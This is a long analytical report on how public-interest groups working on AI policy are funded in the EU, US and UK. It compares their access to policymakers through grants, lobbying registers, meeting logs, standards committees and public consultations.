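For 2026 and 2027 the Fund is sharing €1.8 million among 14 organisations whose grants it renewed. That averages about €129,000 each, or €64,000 a year. If a policy officer in Brussels costs €70,000 a year, including the employer's social contributions and office space, the average grant would pay for about eleven months of one officer's work a year, with nothing left for legal advice, research or travel. All 14 grants together would pay for about thirteen officers.

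The Fund lists thirteen of the grants in *€1.8 million to sustain 14 public interest organisations redirecting AI*. They range from €77,000 for the Spanish investigative newsroom Civio to €200,000 for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties' technology unit. EDRi gets the median amount, €120,000. The European Disability Forum gets €160,000, or €80,000 a year. Its director says the Fund's support gave it a full-time AI policy officer, which fits the estimate of roughly one person per grant. Before that, the forum relied on digital-rights organisations for guidance on AI.

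ANEC, which represents consumers in the committees that write technical standards, will use part of its €118,800 grant to bring in AI technologists who can comment on drafts. A small grant can achieve a lot here because standards committees need specialists more than campaigners, and one competent engineer who reads every draft may achieve more than several people who write open letters. But the engineer has to keep attending for longer than the two years the grant covers.

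In the renewals, 24 groups applied and ten lost their support. The previous round gave €1.89 million to 18 grantees for 18 months, according to *Launching our new Build & Breakthrough initiatives to meet the AI challenge*. Yearly funding for this kind of long-term support has therefore fallen by 29 percent, from €1.26 million to €900,000. The Fund has meanwhile put money into other programmes, including €2 million for 15 projects that try to hold governments and companies accountable for harm from AI. But those grants pay for projects, and a group can't necessarily use them to keep its policy officer.

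Eight of the 14 renewed groups can receive unrestricted money, which they may spend on whatever they need, including legal advice.

#### How hard the grants are to get

The Fund opened a €2 million programme in July 2026 for groups seeking to change how the public thinks about data centres, jobs and young people's use of AI. It expects to support at most 15 projects with up to €150,000 each. In *Building Narrative Power*, it tells applicants that its last call drew 325 applications for 15 grants, a success rate of under 5 percent. If each application took a week to write, together they took about seven years of one person's working time.

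The new programme asks for a short application first and invites only about 25 groups to write a full proposal, which should waste less time. Successful groups usually receive 50 percent of the money at the start, 40 percent midway and 10 percent on completion. A group with a €150,000 grant must therefore find €15,000 elsewhere until the project ends.

Applicants should not normally request more than their previous year's budget, which is a generous ceiling. A group with a budget of €150,000 could win a grant of the same size for the 20 months from February 2027 to September 2028, adding €90,000 a year. More than a third of its income would then come from one funder, which has warned grantees not to rely on an extension.

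Pooling protects a group against the departure of any single foundation and saves it from writing 17 applications. The drawback is that one team decides for all 17 foundations. The partners can still make their own grants, and some do, so a rejection by the Fund is not necessarily final.

### What the groups lack

The Fund has commissioned or supported several studies of what European groups need. In February 2026, it and Civitates, another pooled fund, published one on technical expertise. The researchers concluded that too few groups have the skills to examine AI products themselves, although EU technology laws assume that somebody outside government will do so.

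The funders had offered up to €13,500 for about 20 days of work. Their terms of reference, *Strengthening technical expertise in civil society in Europe* (2025), called for desk research and interviews with campaigners, technologists, funders, regulators and policymakers. They also listed obstacles the funders suspected before the research began, such as dull projects, poor career prospects for technologists and recruitment by technology companies. Pay is very likely part of the problem, since AI companies pay engineers several times what a charity can. The published summary, *Closing the expertise gap*, reports neither pay figures nor the number of interviews.

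The funders offered to find interviewees through their own networks, which include the groups they fund. A grantee has little reason to tell its funder that it already has enough money. The recommendations also suit both funders and grantees, since they call for more money from the EU, national governments and other foundations. The finding may still be true, but the study is better evidence of what kind of help groups want than of how large the shortage is.

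The researchers suggest that the EU give civil society some of the fees and fines it collects under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms. The sums could be large. The Commission fined X, Elon Musk's social network, €120 million in December 2025, almost nine times what the Fund has awarded since 2020. Civitates' *February 2026 newsletter* (2026) says evidence from civil society strongly supported that decision. But if fines paid for the groups that gather such evidence, companies facing fines would argue that their accusers stood to profit. Funding the groups from the yearly fees that large platforms owe regardless of their conduct would avoid most of this problem.

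The Fund worked with Luminate and the Future Narratives Lab on a second study, which used interviews, roundtables and a survey to examine groups' communications. *Shaping the AI debate*, the Fund's account of the results, describes the groups as overstretched and short of communications specialists. Participants blamed short-term grants, which require quick, measurable results and so discourage slow work on public opinion. They also said they lacked a positive vision of AI to offer, which money alone won't fix. The account does not give the number of participants or measure working hours, so "overstretched" is the groups' own description. The €2 million programme followed within months.

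Earlier reports had similar findings. The Fund's *Insights from grantees* (2023) found that groups had gained capacity but still struggled to follow many laws at once while facing well-resourced industry lobbying, and that they worried about money beyond the next few years. A study published by Stiftung Mercator (2024), a German foundation that helps to run the Fund, found a need for skills in campaigning and in the digital policymaking process. The agreement among the reports is weaker evidence than it looks, because funders backed all of them and many of the same groups probably took part.

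### What the British lobbying register leaves out

The UK's register of consultant lobbyists dates from a 2014 law and covers only firms that lobby for paying clients. These firms need to register only if they directly contact ministers or permanent secretaries, the civil servants who head departments. Registered firms list their clients every quarter but do not have to disclose their fees.

An AI company with its own policy staff in London doesn't have to register, whatever it spends and whomever it meets. If it also hires a consultancy that writes to a minister, its name appears on the consultancy's list of clients, but the amount it paid does not. The company can avoid even that by having the consultancy draft the letter and advise on the timing, then sending the letter itself. Company accounts don't show lobbying spending separately either, so there is no British equivalent of the €151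 million figure for Brussels.

### British groups' accounts

Public-interest groups are easier to study if they are charities. In England and Wales, a charity with an income above £25,000 must file accounts within ten months of the end of its financial year, and the charity regulator publishes them.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches how AI and data affect society, has a few dozen staff and is among the best-resourced British groups in the field. The Nuffield Foundation, a charity funded by its own investments, set it up in 2018 with £5 million over five years. The institute is still part of the foundation, and its finances are included in Nuffield's accounts. It also takes outside grants and is the fourteenth group in the Fund's current round. The other thirteen grants have been published and add up to €1.75 million. That leaves about €50,000 of the Fund's total for the institute,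 unless the Fund rounded that total.

Income from an endowment is about as secure as a charity's income can be. The foundation doesn't have to raise next year's money from anyone, and no AI company or government can threaten to withdraw it. But the institute depends on one board of trustees far more than EDRi depends on any single donor. If the trustees changed their priorities, the institute would have to replace most of its budget at once.

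Open Rights Group, which campaigns on privacy and free speech online, began in 2005 when its founders asked 1,000 people to pledge £5 a month, a total of £60,000 a year and enough for one or two employees. It still combines supporters' donations with foundation grants and has a small staff. It is a company, not a charity, which gives it more political freedom but can make its finances harder to follow, because British law lets small companies publish a balance sheet without a statement of income. They must still give their average number of employees.

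Foxglove uses the courts and public campaigns to challenge technology companies and governments. It has €160,000 from the Fund over two years for work on subjects including data centres, Google's AI summaries of news and the conditions of social media moderators. At €80,000 a year, that would again pay for about one person to cover several large subjects. The Fund's new €2 million programme excludes applicants from the UK.

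Which?, the British consumer association, sells subscriptions and product reviews and takes in roughly £100 million a year. Like Consumer Reports in the United States, it is far larger than the AI specialists but covers many other subjects.

### Charity and election law in the UK

A British charity may campaign to change the law if this serves its charitable purpose. It can't support a party or a candidate, and political campaigning can't be its sole purpose. Britain has no fixed limit on lobbying spending like the American one, so a British charity could spend a larger share of its budget on lobbying than an American one, as long as its trustees could explain how this served its purpose. Trustees tend to be cautious, however, and a complaint to the regulator takes up their time even if it fails.

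Election law applies to charities and other groups. In the twelve months before a general election, it covers public campaigning that people could reasonably see as an attempt to influence votes. A group must notify the Electoral Commission before it spends more than £10,000 on such campaigning, and spending limits apply after that. Because the twelve months are counted back from polling day, a campaign that a group has already run may count towards its limit if a prime minister calls an early election.

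The rules cover leaflets, advertisements and rallies aimed at the public, but not private meetings with ministers or answers to government consultations. So they barely affect a company that relies on private meetings, but a group that can't get a meeting and tries to make AI an election issue instead has to keep records of staff time and take legal advice.

### The three jurisdictions compared

| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
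|---|---|---|---|
| Main funders of groups that work on AI | Foundations, a few very rich donors and, for Public First Action, Anthropic | Foundations, often through a pooled fund; EU grants and members' fees for consumer bodies | The Nuffield Foundation for the Ada Lovelace Institute; foundations and supporters for others |
| Dependence on the main funder | High for new groups, low for those with many members | High for small grantees, lower for BEUC and EDRi | Very high for the Ada Lovelace Institute, though its funder is stable |
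| What companies disclose | Federal lobbying spending every quarter, with named lobbyists | A cost band and staff numbers once a year | Nothing about in-house spending |
| What groups disclose | Tax returns, usually late and without donors' names | Whole budget and main funders | Full accounts for charities, sometimes only a balance sheet for small companies |

The American groups have the most money, but probably the least predictable income, because much of it depends on a handful of people who made their fortunes recently. Public First Action alone has raised several times what the European AI & Society Fund has ever awarded. European grants are smaller, but they come from institutions that publish their plans years ahead, which makes it easier to keep a policy officer through a long negotiation.

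Companies' lobbying disclosure is best in the United States. Issue One (2025) could report that Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $12.2 million on lobbying in the first nine months of 2025, and that Meta had hired 87 lobbyists. The EU register would show a change in spending up to a year later, and only if it moved the company into a different spending band. UK disclosures would not show it at all, so a British group that wants to show how much companies outspend it has to use EU or US figures.

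## Meeting logs and membership lists: who reaches policymakers

The EU publishes more about whom its officials meet than the United States or the United Kingdom does, so the best counts of who reaches policymakers on AI come from Brussels. Most of these counts were produced by campaign groups that want tighter limits on corporate lobbying, but the groups work from public records that anyone can check.

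### Meetings in Brussels

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) covers meetings held in 2023 about AI, while the EU institutions were negotiating the AI Act. Two later counts aren't limited to AI. Kergueno's *Who really has the EU's ear* (2026) analyses every lobby meeting the Commission logged between December 2024 and late April 2026. The Good Lobby's *How do corporate lobby groups shape the EU agenda* (2026) relays a count of meetings in 2025 with 13 commissioners involved in "simplification", the Commission's programme for cutting regulation.

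| Whose meetings | Period | Total | With business | With civil society or NGOs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior Commission officials, on AI | 2023 | 97 | 87% | 12% |
| Members of the European Parliament (MEPs), on AI | January to October 2023 | 277 | 67% | About 10% |
| Commission officials, on any subject | December 2024 to April 2026 | 27,523 | – | 16% |
| 13 commissioners involved in simplification | 2025 | – | 84% | 7.8% |

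For the parliamentary figure, the researchers counted a meeting as about AI if the MEP had mentioned AI, in any language, in the title or a related field. This method would miss a meeting listed as "digital policy" even if it was entirely about AI, and would give full weight to a meeting where AI was the last of six items.

Lobbying was heaviest when companies had the most to lose. MEPs logged 67 AI meetings in March 2023, when the Parliament's lead negotiators proposed treating systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. The business share of meetings was also higher in 2023 than in 2019 to 2022, when it was 56 percent. PYMNTS reported an earlier tally of at least 565 meetings on the AI Act between MEPs and business interests.

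AI was the technology industry's most lobbied topic in the first half of 2025, according to MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025). Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules* reports that companies declared 146 meetings with the Commission and 232 with MEPs, about three every working day in total. The meetings were often about AI regulation or the code of practice for general-purpose AI. Amazon took part in 43 of the Commission meetings and Apple in 29, according to AppleInsider's *Apple spent more than ever lobbying politicians in the EU in 2025*. These counts include only companies, so they can't show what share of officials' time went to anyone else.

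In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would loosen parts of the AI Act and of EU data protection law. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026) reports that Meta had met far-right MEPs 38 times since the 2024 election, compared with once in the previous five-year parliament. Some of that rise reflects better records, because all MEPs must now publish their meetings. MEPs logged almost as many meetings in the first two years of this parliament as in all five years of the last one. The far right also won more seats in 2024. These changes are too small to explain the whole rise, so Meta very probably did change its approach.

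According to the Council of the EU, the Commission's consultation on the Omnibus included open calls for comment, a panel of small businesses, "implementation dialogues" and "reality checks". The Commission chooses which stakeholders to invite to the dialogues and reality checks, so an ordinary list of lobbying requests would not include them.

### Ministers' meetings in the UK

British departments publish quarterly lists of ministers' meetings that give the date, a name and a few words about the purpose of each one. Entries have no subject code, so anyone counting AI meetings has to decide whether to include one with Google "to discuss growth". Google may meet the same minister as an investor, a government supplier and a company the government may regulate, while a privacy group comes only to discuss regulation. A simple ratio of meetings with technology firms to meetings with civil society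 groups therefore overstates the imbalance on regulation, although firms can raise regulation at any of their meetings.

The lists also include little about what was discussed. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, dined with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in March and April 2025. The Guardian later reported that the two had discussed giving everyone in the UK the paid version of ChatGPT, which could have cost £2 billion. People close to the talks said Kyle never took the idea seriously.

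Public-interest groups have also complained about being left out of larger events. In an open letter before the government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, more than 100 signatories objected that the summit had sidelined the workers and communities most affected by AI. The Trades Union Congress, Open Rights Group and the campaign group Connected by Data organised the letter.

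### Hearings, forums and the White House

In the US Congress, the majority party on a committee chooses most of the witnesses for a hearing, and the minority usually chooses at least one. When a Senate committee held a hearing in May 2025 on winning the AI race, all four witnesses were executives, from OpenAI, Microsoft, the chip designer AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave. Two weeks later, a House subcommittee discussed whether Congress should stop the states from regulating AI. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the large AI companies, was the only one of the four witnesses from a public-interest group. The others were a venture capitalist and representatives of the US Chamber of Commerce and a free-market think tank.

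The Senate's AI Insight Forums of 2023 drew a more mixed group. Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, invited more than 150 people to nine sessions that were closed to the public. The first brought together the heads of OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia with the president of the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, and civil rights leaders. This was valuable access for a union, since dozens of senators attended, but attending one session does not replace the regular contact that a lobbying staff provides.

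Less is public about the executive branch. Unlike the Biden administration, the Trump administration does not publish White House visitor logs. The White House office that reviews draft regulations lists its meetings with outsiders, but only those about rules under review, and much of US AI policy in 2025 and 2026 has come through executive orders and export decisions. Most of what is known comes from journalists. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump several times in 2025, when Nvidia raised its lobbying budget from $640,000 to $4.9 million. Trump eased the limits on selling Nvidia's chips to China in July and again in December. This sequence is consistent with Nvidia influencing Trump, but also with Trump already favoring the sale of more American chips. There is no comparable record of how often opponents of the sales met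 with him.

### What the logs leave out

Meeting logs rarely cover phone calls and text messages. In 2020 David Cameron, a former British prime minister working for the finance company Greensill, texted the chancellor, Rishi Sunak, to ask for access to an emergency loan scheme. The press revealed the texts to the public only the following year.

Logs also leave out most junior staff, who often write the first draft. The Commission has reduced this gap since December 2024 by requiring more than 1,400 officials to publish their meetings. Before then, only those at the very top had to. Partly because of this change, the Commission logged more meetings in the following 17 months than in the previous five years, so the increase is not evidence that lobbying grew.

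Other forms of access don't involve a meeting with a lobbyist. Transparency International EU's *Call to withdraw European Parliament’s Digital Omnibus rapporteur appointment* complains that the MEP leading the Parliament's work on the Digital Omnibus had worked at Meta and did not declare it as a potential conflict of interest. A government can also argue an industry's case. Kroet (2025) reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission opposing the code.

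Finally, meeting counts give every entry equal weight. A commissioner might spend fifteen minutes with a children's charity and two hours with a cloud company discussing the wording of a legal article, and each would count as one meeting. The counts also include meetings that went badly for the lobbyist. The minutes, which the Commission must now publish, could help distinguish these cases, but they tend to be short.

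### Commissioners, advisers and civil servants

The seniority of the official also matters. In *Lobbying the executive branch*, Albareda, Saz-Carranza and colleagues (2022) studied 3,359 business groups and NGOs that had met at least one top Commission official between November 2014 and February 2021. They recorded whether each group had met officials at each of three levels: commissioners, whom they call political heads; political advisers in commissioners' private offices; and directors-general, the civil servants who run the departments. They then compared business groups with NGOs, controlling for resources, range of interests, presence in Brussels, years on the lobbying register and membership of the Commission's expert groups.

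A business group had a 33.3 percent chance of having met a director-general, compared with 23.5 percent for an NGO. The figures were 80.9 and 75.5 percent for political advisers. They were 55.8 and 55.4 percent for commissioners, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers had expected advisers to treat both sides equally and commissioners to favour NGOs, but the results matched neither prediction.

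Their explanation is that civil servants need technical information to write workable rules, while commissioners are in the public eye and want to look even-handed. Advisers are less visible, so a commissioner may be able to appear neutral while the private office meets the companies. The researchers can't tell how much of the pattern comes from officials' choices and how much from whom each group asks to meet. NGOs may prefer to meet a commissioner because their members will notice. If so, some of them are seeking meetings at too senior a level. The commissioner sets the direction, but a director-general's staff decide what counts as, say, adequate testing of a model, and a group that never meets them has to contest the wording after it is written.

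The finding about commissioners is narrower than it sounds. Everyone in the main sample had already reached somebody senior. Among all 10,243 groups on the register, business had the advantage at every level, commissioners included. The study also records only whether a group got in, not how often, so a company with forty meetings and a charity with one look identical. That is how commissioners can show no bias in this study and yet have spent 84 percent of the meetings in The Good Lobby's figures with business. (The years and the commissioners also differ.)

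### Do numbers and expertise explain the gap?

One of the two standard answers officials give to such figures is that there are more companies than NGOs. Kergueno's data allow a rough test of this. Companies and business associations make up 47 percent of the organisations on the EU register, and NGOs make up 27 percent. If meetings were proportional to registrations, NGOs would attend about 27 percent of them, but they attend 16 percent. The larger number of companies therefore explains some of the gap but leaves much of it unexplained.

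Size seems to matter more. Of more than 17,000 organisations, 500 account for 47 percent of the Commission's meetings, and 84 of the top 100 represent corporate interests. A small software firm in Porto probably has no more access than a small charity there. Nobody publishes refused or unanswered requests, so the same figures could arise if the Commission accepted every request but NGOs asked for fewer meetings. Even then, the gap would reflect a difference in resources, because requesting meetings takes staff.

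The other answer is that firms know things regulators need to know. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) made this argument about technical standards, calling the industry majority a "functional feature" of such work. The argument is partly right, because only the developer of a model knows exactly how it was trained, and a rule written without that knowledge may be useless.

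In 2023, senior Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI, one of them with academics or research institutes. If officials mainly wanted technical knowledge, we would expect them to meet many more academics, who can also explain how models work and have less at stake. This suggests that companies got most of the meetings for reasons beyond their expertise, such as their economic weight or their persistence in asking. The evidence isn't decisive, because the Commission also hears from researchers through its own science service and expert panels.

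### The advisory forum and the code's working groups

A committee seat offers more than a single meeting because it comes with documents and repeated contact. The AI Act sets up a forum to advise the Commission and member states, and requires a balance between its commercial and non-commercial members. The Commission appoints the members, except for five permanent ones, which include the EU's fundamental rights agency and three standards bodies. The forum has to meet only twice a year, which even a tiny organisation can manage, but its opinions are not binding.

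Labels such as "academic" also need checking for industry ties. At least nine academics and civil society members on the EU's earlier expert group on AI ethics, formed in 2018, came from institutions with funding ties to large technology companies, according to *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group*. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) joined the group only after one of its member unions gave up a seat.

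The code of practice explains how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the AI Act. Independent experts chaired the four working groups that drafted it in 2024 and 2025. Participation was broad on paper, as more than 1,000 people and organisations asked to take part and the Commission's AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations. Google complained in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outweighed the model developers.

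Google was right by headcount, but Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, which draws on interviews with participants, describes two levels of access. Model developers had their own workshops with the chairs, and about half of the companies on the invitation list were American. The other 350 or so organisations attended large online meetings where they could not unmute themselves or type comments. They submitted questions in advance and voted on them, and the AI Office normally took the ten with the most votes. Civil society groups had one workshop of their own, after the third draft, where organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible.

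Participants could not easily form alliances. The secretary general of the European Writers' Council, which publicly called the procedure flawed, had not received a full list of participants, so she wrote down the names on her screen and looked them up afterwards. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, argued that a few leading US companies again had privileged access near the end of drafting.

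There is a case for the developers' workshops. The code is voluntary and applies to developers, so the chairs needed to find out what developers could do and would sign. The Act did not require the AI Office to include civil society, and Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain thought the arrangement could pass for a compromise. But none of this required the AI Office to withhold the workshops' minutes, which participants say it had promised to share. A small group could have read them in an hour and learned which passages were in danger.

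### Who writes the technical standards

JTC 21, the AI standards committee of CEN and CENELEC, publishes no membership list. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) used mainly LinkedIn searches to identify 143 people who claimed to be involved or whom others had named. Of these, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55 percent. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13, or 9 percent, from civil society.

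The Commission put the real membership at more than 200, so the sample misses at least 57 people. If the total were exactly 200, the share from corporations and consultancies could be between 39 and 68 percent. Consultants have a commercial reason to advertise such work online, which may inflate their share of the sample. The Commission's reply narrows the range by accepting that industry has the majority. The Commission adds that civil society is better represented than in work on other safety standards, which is plausible because few campaigners have taken an interest in subjects such as the flammability of toys.

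Civil society also has few members in the national bodies that send delegations to JTC 21. Two of the 89 members of the British body's AI committee come from civil society. In the French body, the share is about 4 percent.

#### Why unpaid work favours firms

Standards work is unpaid, but large companies already have teams for it. They also benefit if a standard resembles their existing internal policies, because it will be cheap to follow. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part for a long time, says that drafting often starts with an open call for text, and those who already have a policy can shape the draft from the start. A consumer group would have to write its text from scratch.

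Newcomers also start with less access and experience. One non-profit expert waited nine months to get access to the documents, while some colleagues had been doing this work for twenty years. Collecting unions' comments and attending the meetings is a full-time job, according to Natalia Giorgi of ETUC. Academics could fill some of the gap, but White and Larsson (2025), in *Standards development for the EU AI Act*, point out that this would take time from their other work. A lecturer who worked on a draft standard, for example, would have less time for the publications on which promotion depends.

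Attendance drops quickly as a result. An officer on one national AI committee said about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the standards.

A multinational with offices in several countries can also join each country's national body and so have a say in several delegations' votes. One expert described seeing people from seven countries raise their hands to make similar points, and then discovering that they had the same line manager. The EU gives some money to ETUC and the three other organisations with non-voting seats, and has offered grants to other experts, but participants told Corporate Europe Observatory that this funding is often not enough.

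Still, the majority does not win every dispute. Large companies wanted the committee to adopt an existing international standard on managing AI, which a Microsoft employee had edited. Other experts objected that it dealt with risks to the organisation and not to people's rights. The committee went through it line by line. The objectors could point to the text of the Act, and the Commission agreed that the standard did not fit it. However, the dispute took over a year, and a delay is harder for a charity on a two-year grant to withstand than for a company.

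More seats for civil society might not be enough. The Ada Lovelace Institute argued during the AI Act negotiations that wider participation was unlikely to give the committees the political and legal guidance they need. For example, how much discrimination a hiring system should be allowed to produce is a political and legal question rather than an engineering one, even with more campaigners on the committees.

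### Counting influence in the news

Researchers have also looked for influence in press reports, which can contain information missing from official logs. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) analysed 100 news articles. They drew 25 at random from articles team members had been sharing with one another. The other 75 were Reuters stories published around the AI summits in the UK, South Korea and France and the final AI Act negotiations.

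The team sorted what they found into 27 "mechanisms" in five categories:

- direct influence on policy, such as lobbying and political donations
- conflicting involvement, such as officials moving to jobs in industry
- market influence, such as setting standards through industry consortia
- elusion of law, which covers breaking laws or stretching their meaning
- influence over public debate and knowledge, such as funding research or playing down risks

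They counted 249 instances, and only 11 articles had none. The most common categories were influence over debate and elusion of law. The argument that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16 percent of the articles, and complaints about red tape in 15 percent.

Two people coded each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same ones for 44 and none of the same ones for 35, then settled their differences by discussion. So the categories are hard to apply, and another team might well reach a different total.

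The counts also depend heavily on where the articles came from. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles the researchers collected themselves but in only 3 percent of the Reuters ones. News agencies report lawsuits, speeches and summits because these happen in public on known dates, while a private conversation about a draft law becomes news only if someone leaks it. The search added to this effect by selecting headlines with words such as "antitrust", "summit" and the names of large companies. A count of news stories therefore measures what journalists noticed as well as what companies did, and it probably undercounts the methods that work best in private.

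Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how much capture occurs or whether any mechanism changed a rule. They also use "capture" loosely, since a company that hypes its product or complains about red tape has not captured anyone. Their list of mechanisms is more useful as a guide to where to look for capture. It includes several routes, such as research funding and jobs for former officials, that no register of meetings would record.

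## Studies of consultation responses: what open comment does for groups with few resources

Open comment is the easiest form of access for public-interest groups because anyone may respond for free. It is also the easiest to study because many governments publish the responses.

### Who responds

In February 2025 the White House asked the public what to include in its AI Action Plan, which would set out the Trump administration's priorities for AI. NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, published 10,068 responses. *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), an analysis by the Washington think tank IFP, attributes 93 percent of them to individuals. About 95 percent of those individuals wrote about copyright, which also drew many artists to a UK consultation. NITRD received only 333 responses to a later request for comment on the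 government's AI research strategy. Turnout probably depends less on the procedure than on whether a subject threatens many people's livelihoods and whether somebody organises them.

In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) counted the respondents to three smaller consultations, in the United States, Australia and Colombia. The American one, run by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), asked about powerful AI models that anyone can download. The table adds figures for the European Commission's 2020 consultation on its AI white paper, which preceded the AI Act, from the memorandum that accompanied the draft Act.

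| Consultation | Responses | Individuals | Firms and trade associations | Nonprofits and unions | Academia and think tanks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, AI Action Plan, 2025 | 10,068 | 93% | – | – | – |
| US, downloadable models, 2024 | 326 | 74% | 12% | 5% | 8% |
| EU, AI white paper, 2020 | 1,215 | 33% | 29% | 13% | 13% |
| Australia, responsible AI, 2023 | 447 published | 36% | 30% | 15% | 15% |
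| Colombia, AI roadmap, 2024 | 73 | 1% | 25% | 4% | 58% |

Colombia's form asked respondents which sector they worked in, so hardly any of them are counted as individuals. Open comment does let in people who rarely get a meeting with officials. Businesses outnumbered nonprofits and unions by a little over two to one in the EU, Australian and NTIA consultations, compared with seven to one in senior Commission officials' AI meetings in 2023.

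Category labels can obscure who responded. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, put 9,318 of the Action Plan responses under "civil society", but their category includes every individual, all trade associations and companies such as JPMorgan and PepsiCo. They discarded only 485 responses as unserious, off-topic or vague, whereas IFP, reading the same documents, considered over 90 percent of the individuals' responses, more than 8,300, to be very short and without substance. A short response can still report a harm without proposing a policy, as when an artist writes two sentences about losing work to an image generator.

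### What commenters put in their responses

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied the evidence that commenters give US agencies. They collected 40 dockets (the public files for proposed rules and requests for information) that were closely related to AI and had led to some government response, such as guidance or a report.

The dockets held 13,698 comments. The researchers removed 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, because earlier work suggested that such comments rarely contain much substance. They also removed 582 other items, including unreadable files, supplementary documents and near-identical letters from mass campaigns, which left 2,664 comments. Their statistical output lists only 26 dockets for these comments, so the other 14 appear to have been excluded at some point.

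The team used a language model to extract the citations and tested it against comments they had annotated by hand. They then used a regression to estimate how citation counts differ between types of commenter when other measured factors are equal. The main one of these factors was length, because longer comments cite more. The regression also accounted for organisations that cite heavily everywhere and for dockets that invite more citations.

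| Commenter | Citations relative to a business | 95% confidence interval | Approximate citations at typical length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 1 | – | 4.0 |
| Individual | 0.62 | 0.48–0.79 | 2.5 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 1.33–2.08 | 6.7 |
| Government body | 2.15 | 1.29–3.59 | 8.6 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 | 1.83–2.95 | 9.3 |
| University | 2.40 | 1.74–3.32 | 9.6 |

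Civil society comments contained about 2.3 times as many citations as business comments of the same length. The groups cited more sources of every type, including research, law, government documents and websites. The civil society category is based on an organisation's main activity, so it can include nonprofits that technology firms fund.

The regression suggests that civil society groups document their claims more thoroughly, not that they have better information. Groups with less money can still cite many sources, because a charity can quote a university's study without paying for one. A company can write from its own experience of the product. If it reports test results from its own model, it may cite nothing and still tell the agency something that nobody else knows. The citation count also gives a news story the same weight as a court ruling.

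#### Why trade associations differ from firms

Trade associations cited legal sources at 3.3 times the rate of individual businesses and government documents at 2.3 times, but used research about as much. Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labour, in which firms describe their own situation and their associations argue in the language of regulators. This makes economic sense because fifty firms can share the cost of one legal brief and then each send a short letter supporting it. Looking only at the firms' letters would therefore underestimate what industry has submitted. The remaining gap between trade associations and civil society groups is small and could be due to chance.

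Producing original evidence takes more money than citing it, and 38 commenters accounted for 55 percent of all citations to a commenter's own work. Thirteen of them were civil society organisations and ten were businesses, so well-resourced institutions of several kinds have the advantage of producing their own evidence.

#### The people who drop out of the data

Individuals wrote 8,327 of the short comments that the researchers removed, or 61 percent of all comments in the original dockets. The 0.62 figure therefore describes only the unusual individuals who wrote at least two pages. Removing short comments is reasonable in a study of citations, but the remaining 2,664 comments do not represent what the public told the government.

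Short comments also differ from long ones in content. Imbue, an AI company, read individuals' responses to an earlier NTIA consultation on AI accountability. It found that job loss and copyright came up much more often than discrimination or uncontrollable systems, the risks many experts stress.

Researchers who analyse only the text typed into a web form will miss the many organisations that submit their comments as attachments. Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, found that 57 percent of comments to the Environmental Protection Agency consisted only of an attachment.

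### What governments did with the responses

Tran and colleagues could not test whether any of this evidence had an effect, because many of the dockets have not produced a regulation. An agency may also read a carefully sourced comment and then decide on political grounds.

For the AI Action Plan, researchers can at least compare the responses with the final plan. Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Voice Counts?*, used software that groups documents by topic and found that the plan mainly reflected the private sector's concerns, such as security and development, and reflected individuals' concerns less. *AI in every home*, by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, compared the plan with the 755 responses that did not come from individuals. The plan took up calls for AI education, energy infrastructure and public-private collaboration, but not many organisations'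 calls for copyright guidance, a federal privacy law and safeguards for high-risk uses. It also gave a high priority to opposing "woke AI", which few organisations had mentioned.

It is not clear that business won the consultation, because the administration might have produced the same plan if nobody had commented. The president had ordered the plan in January, in an executive order about removing barriers to American leadership in AI, before the request for comments went out. The administration already agreed with much of what companies went on to write.

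#### The three-country study

Aaronson and Moreno asked whether each of the three governments they studied had publicised its consultation, prepared people to respond and shown how it used the responses.

Colombia did worst. Its science ministry released a draft AI roadmap two days before the consultation opened, did not attach it to the announcement, and closed the consultation after eight days. One respondent complained that the document was hard to find. The ministry published the final version six days later, with the same structure and content as the draft. It told the researchers that its staff had analysed the comments carefully and incorporated relevant ones, but the roadmap doesn't identify any resulting changes.

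The NTIA gave people 36 days to comment and asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, most of which respondents left unanswered. The agency's head later said that it had "listened to concerns", without saying which. In its July 2024 report, the agency recommended against restricting downloadable models for the time being. This suited the anonymous commenters, who had strongly favoured open models, and also Meta, which releases such models. The report did not show whose comments had influenced the recommendation.

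Australia allowed nine weeks for comments and held roundtables and a virtual town hall. Its interim response matched concerns to planned measures, such as a temporary expert group on AI safeguards. It also referred to particular submissions, including one from an anonymous individual.

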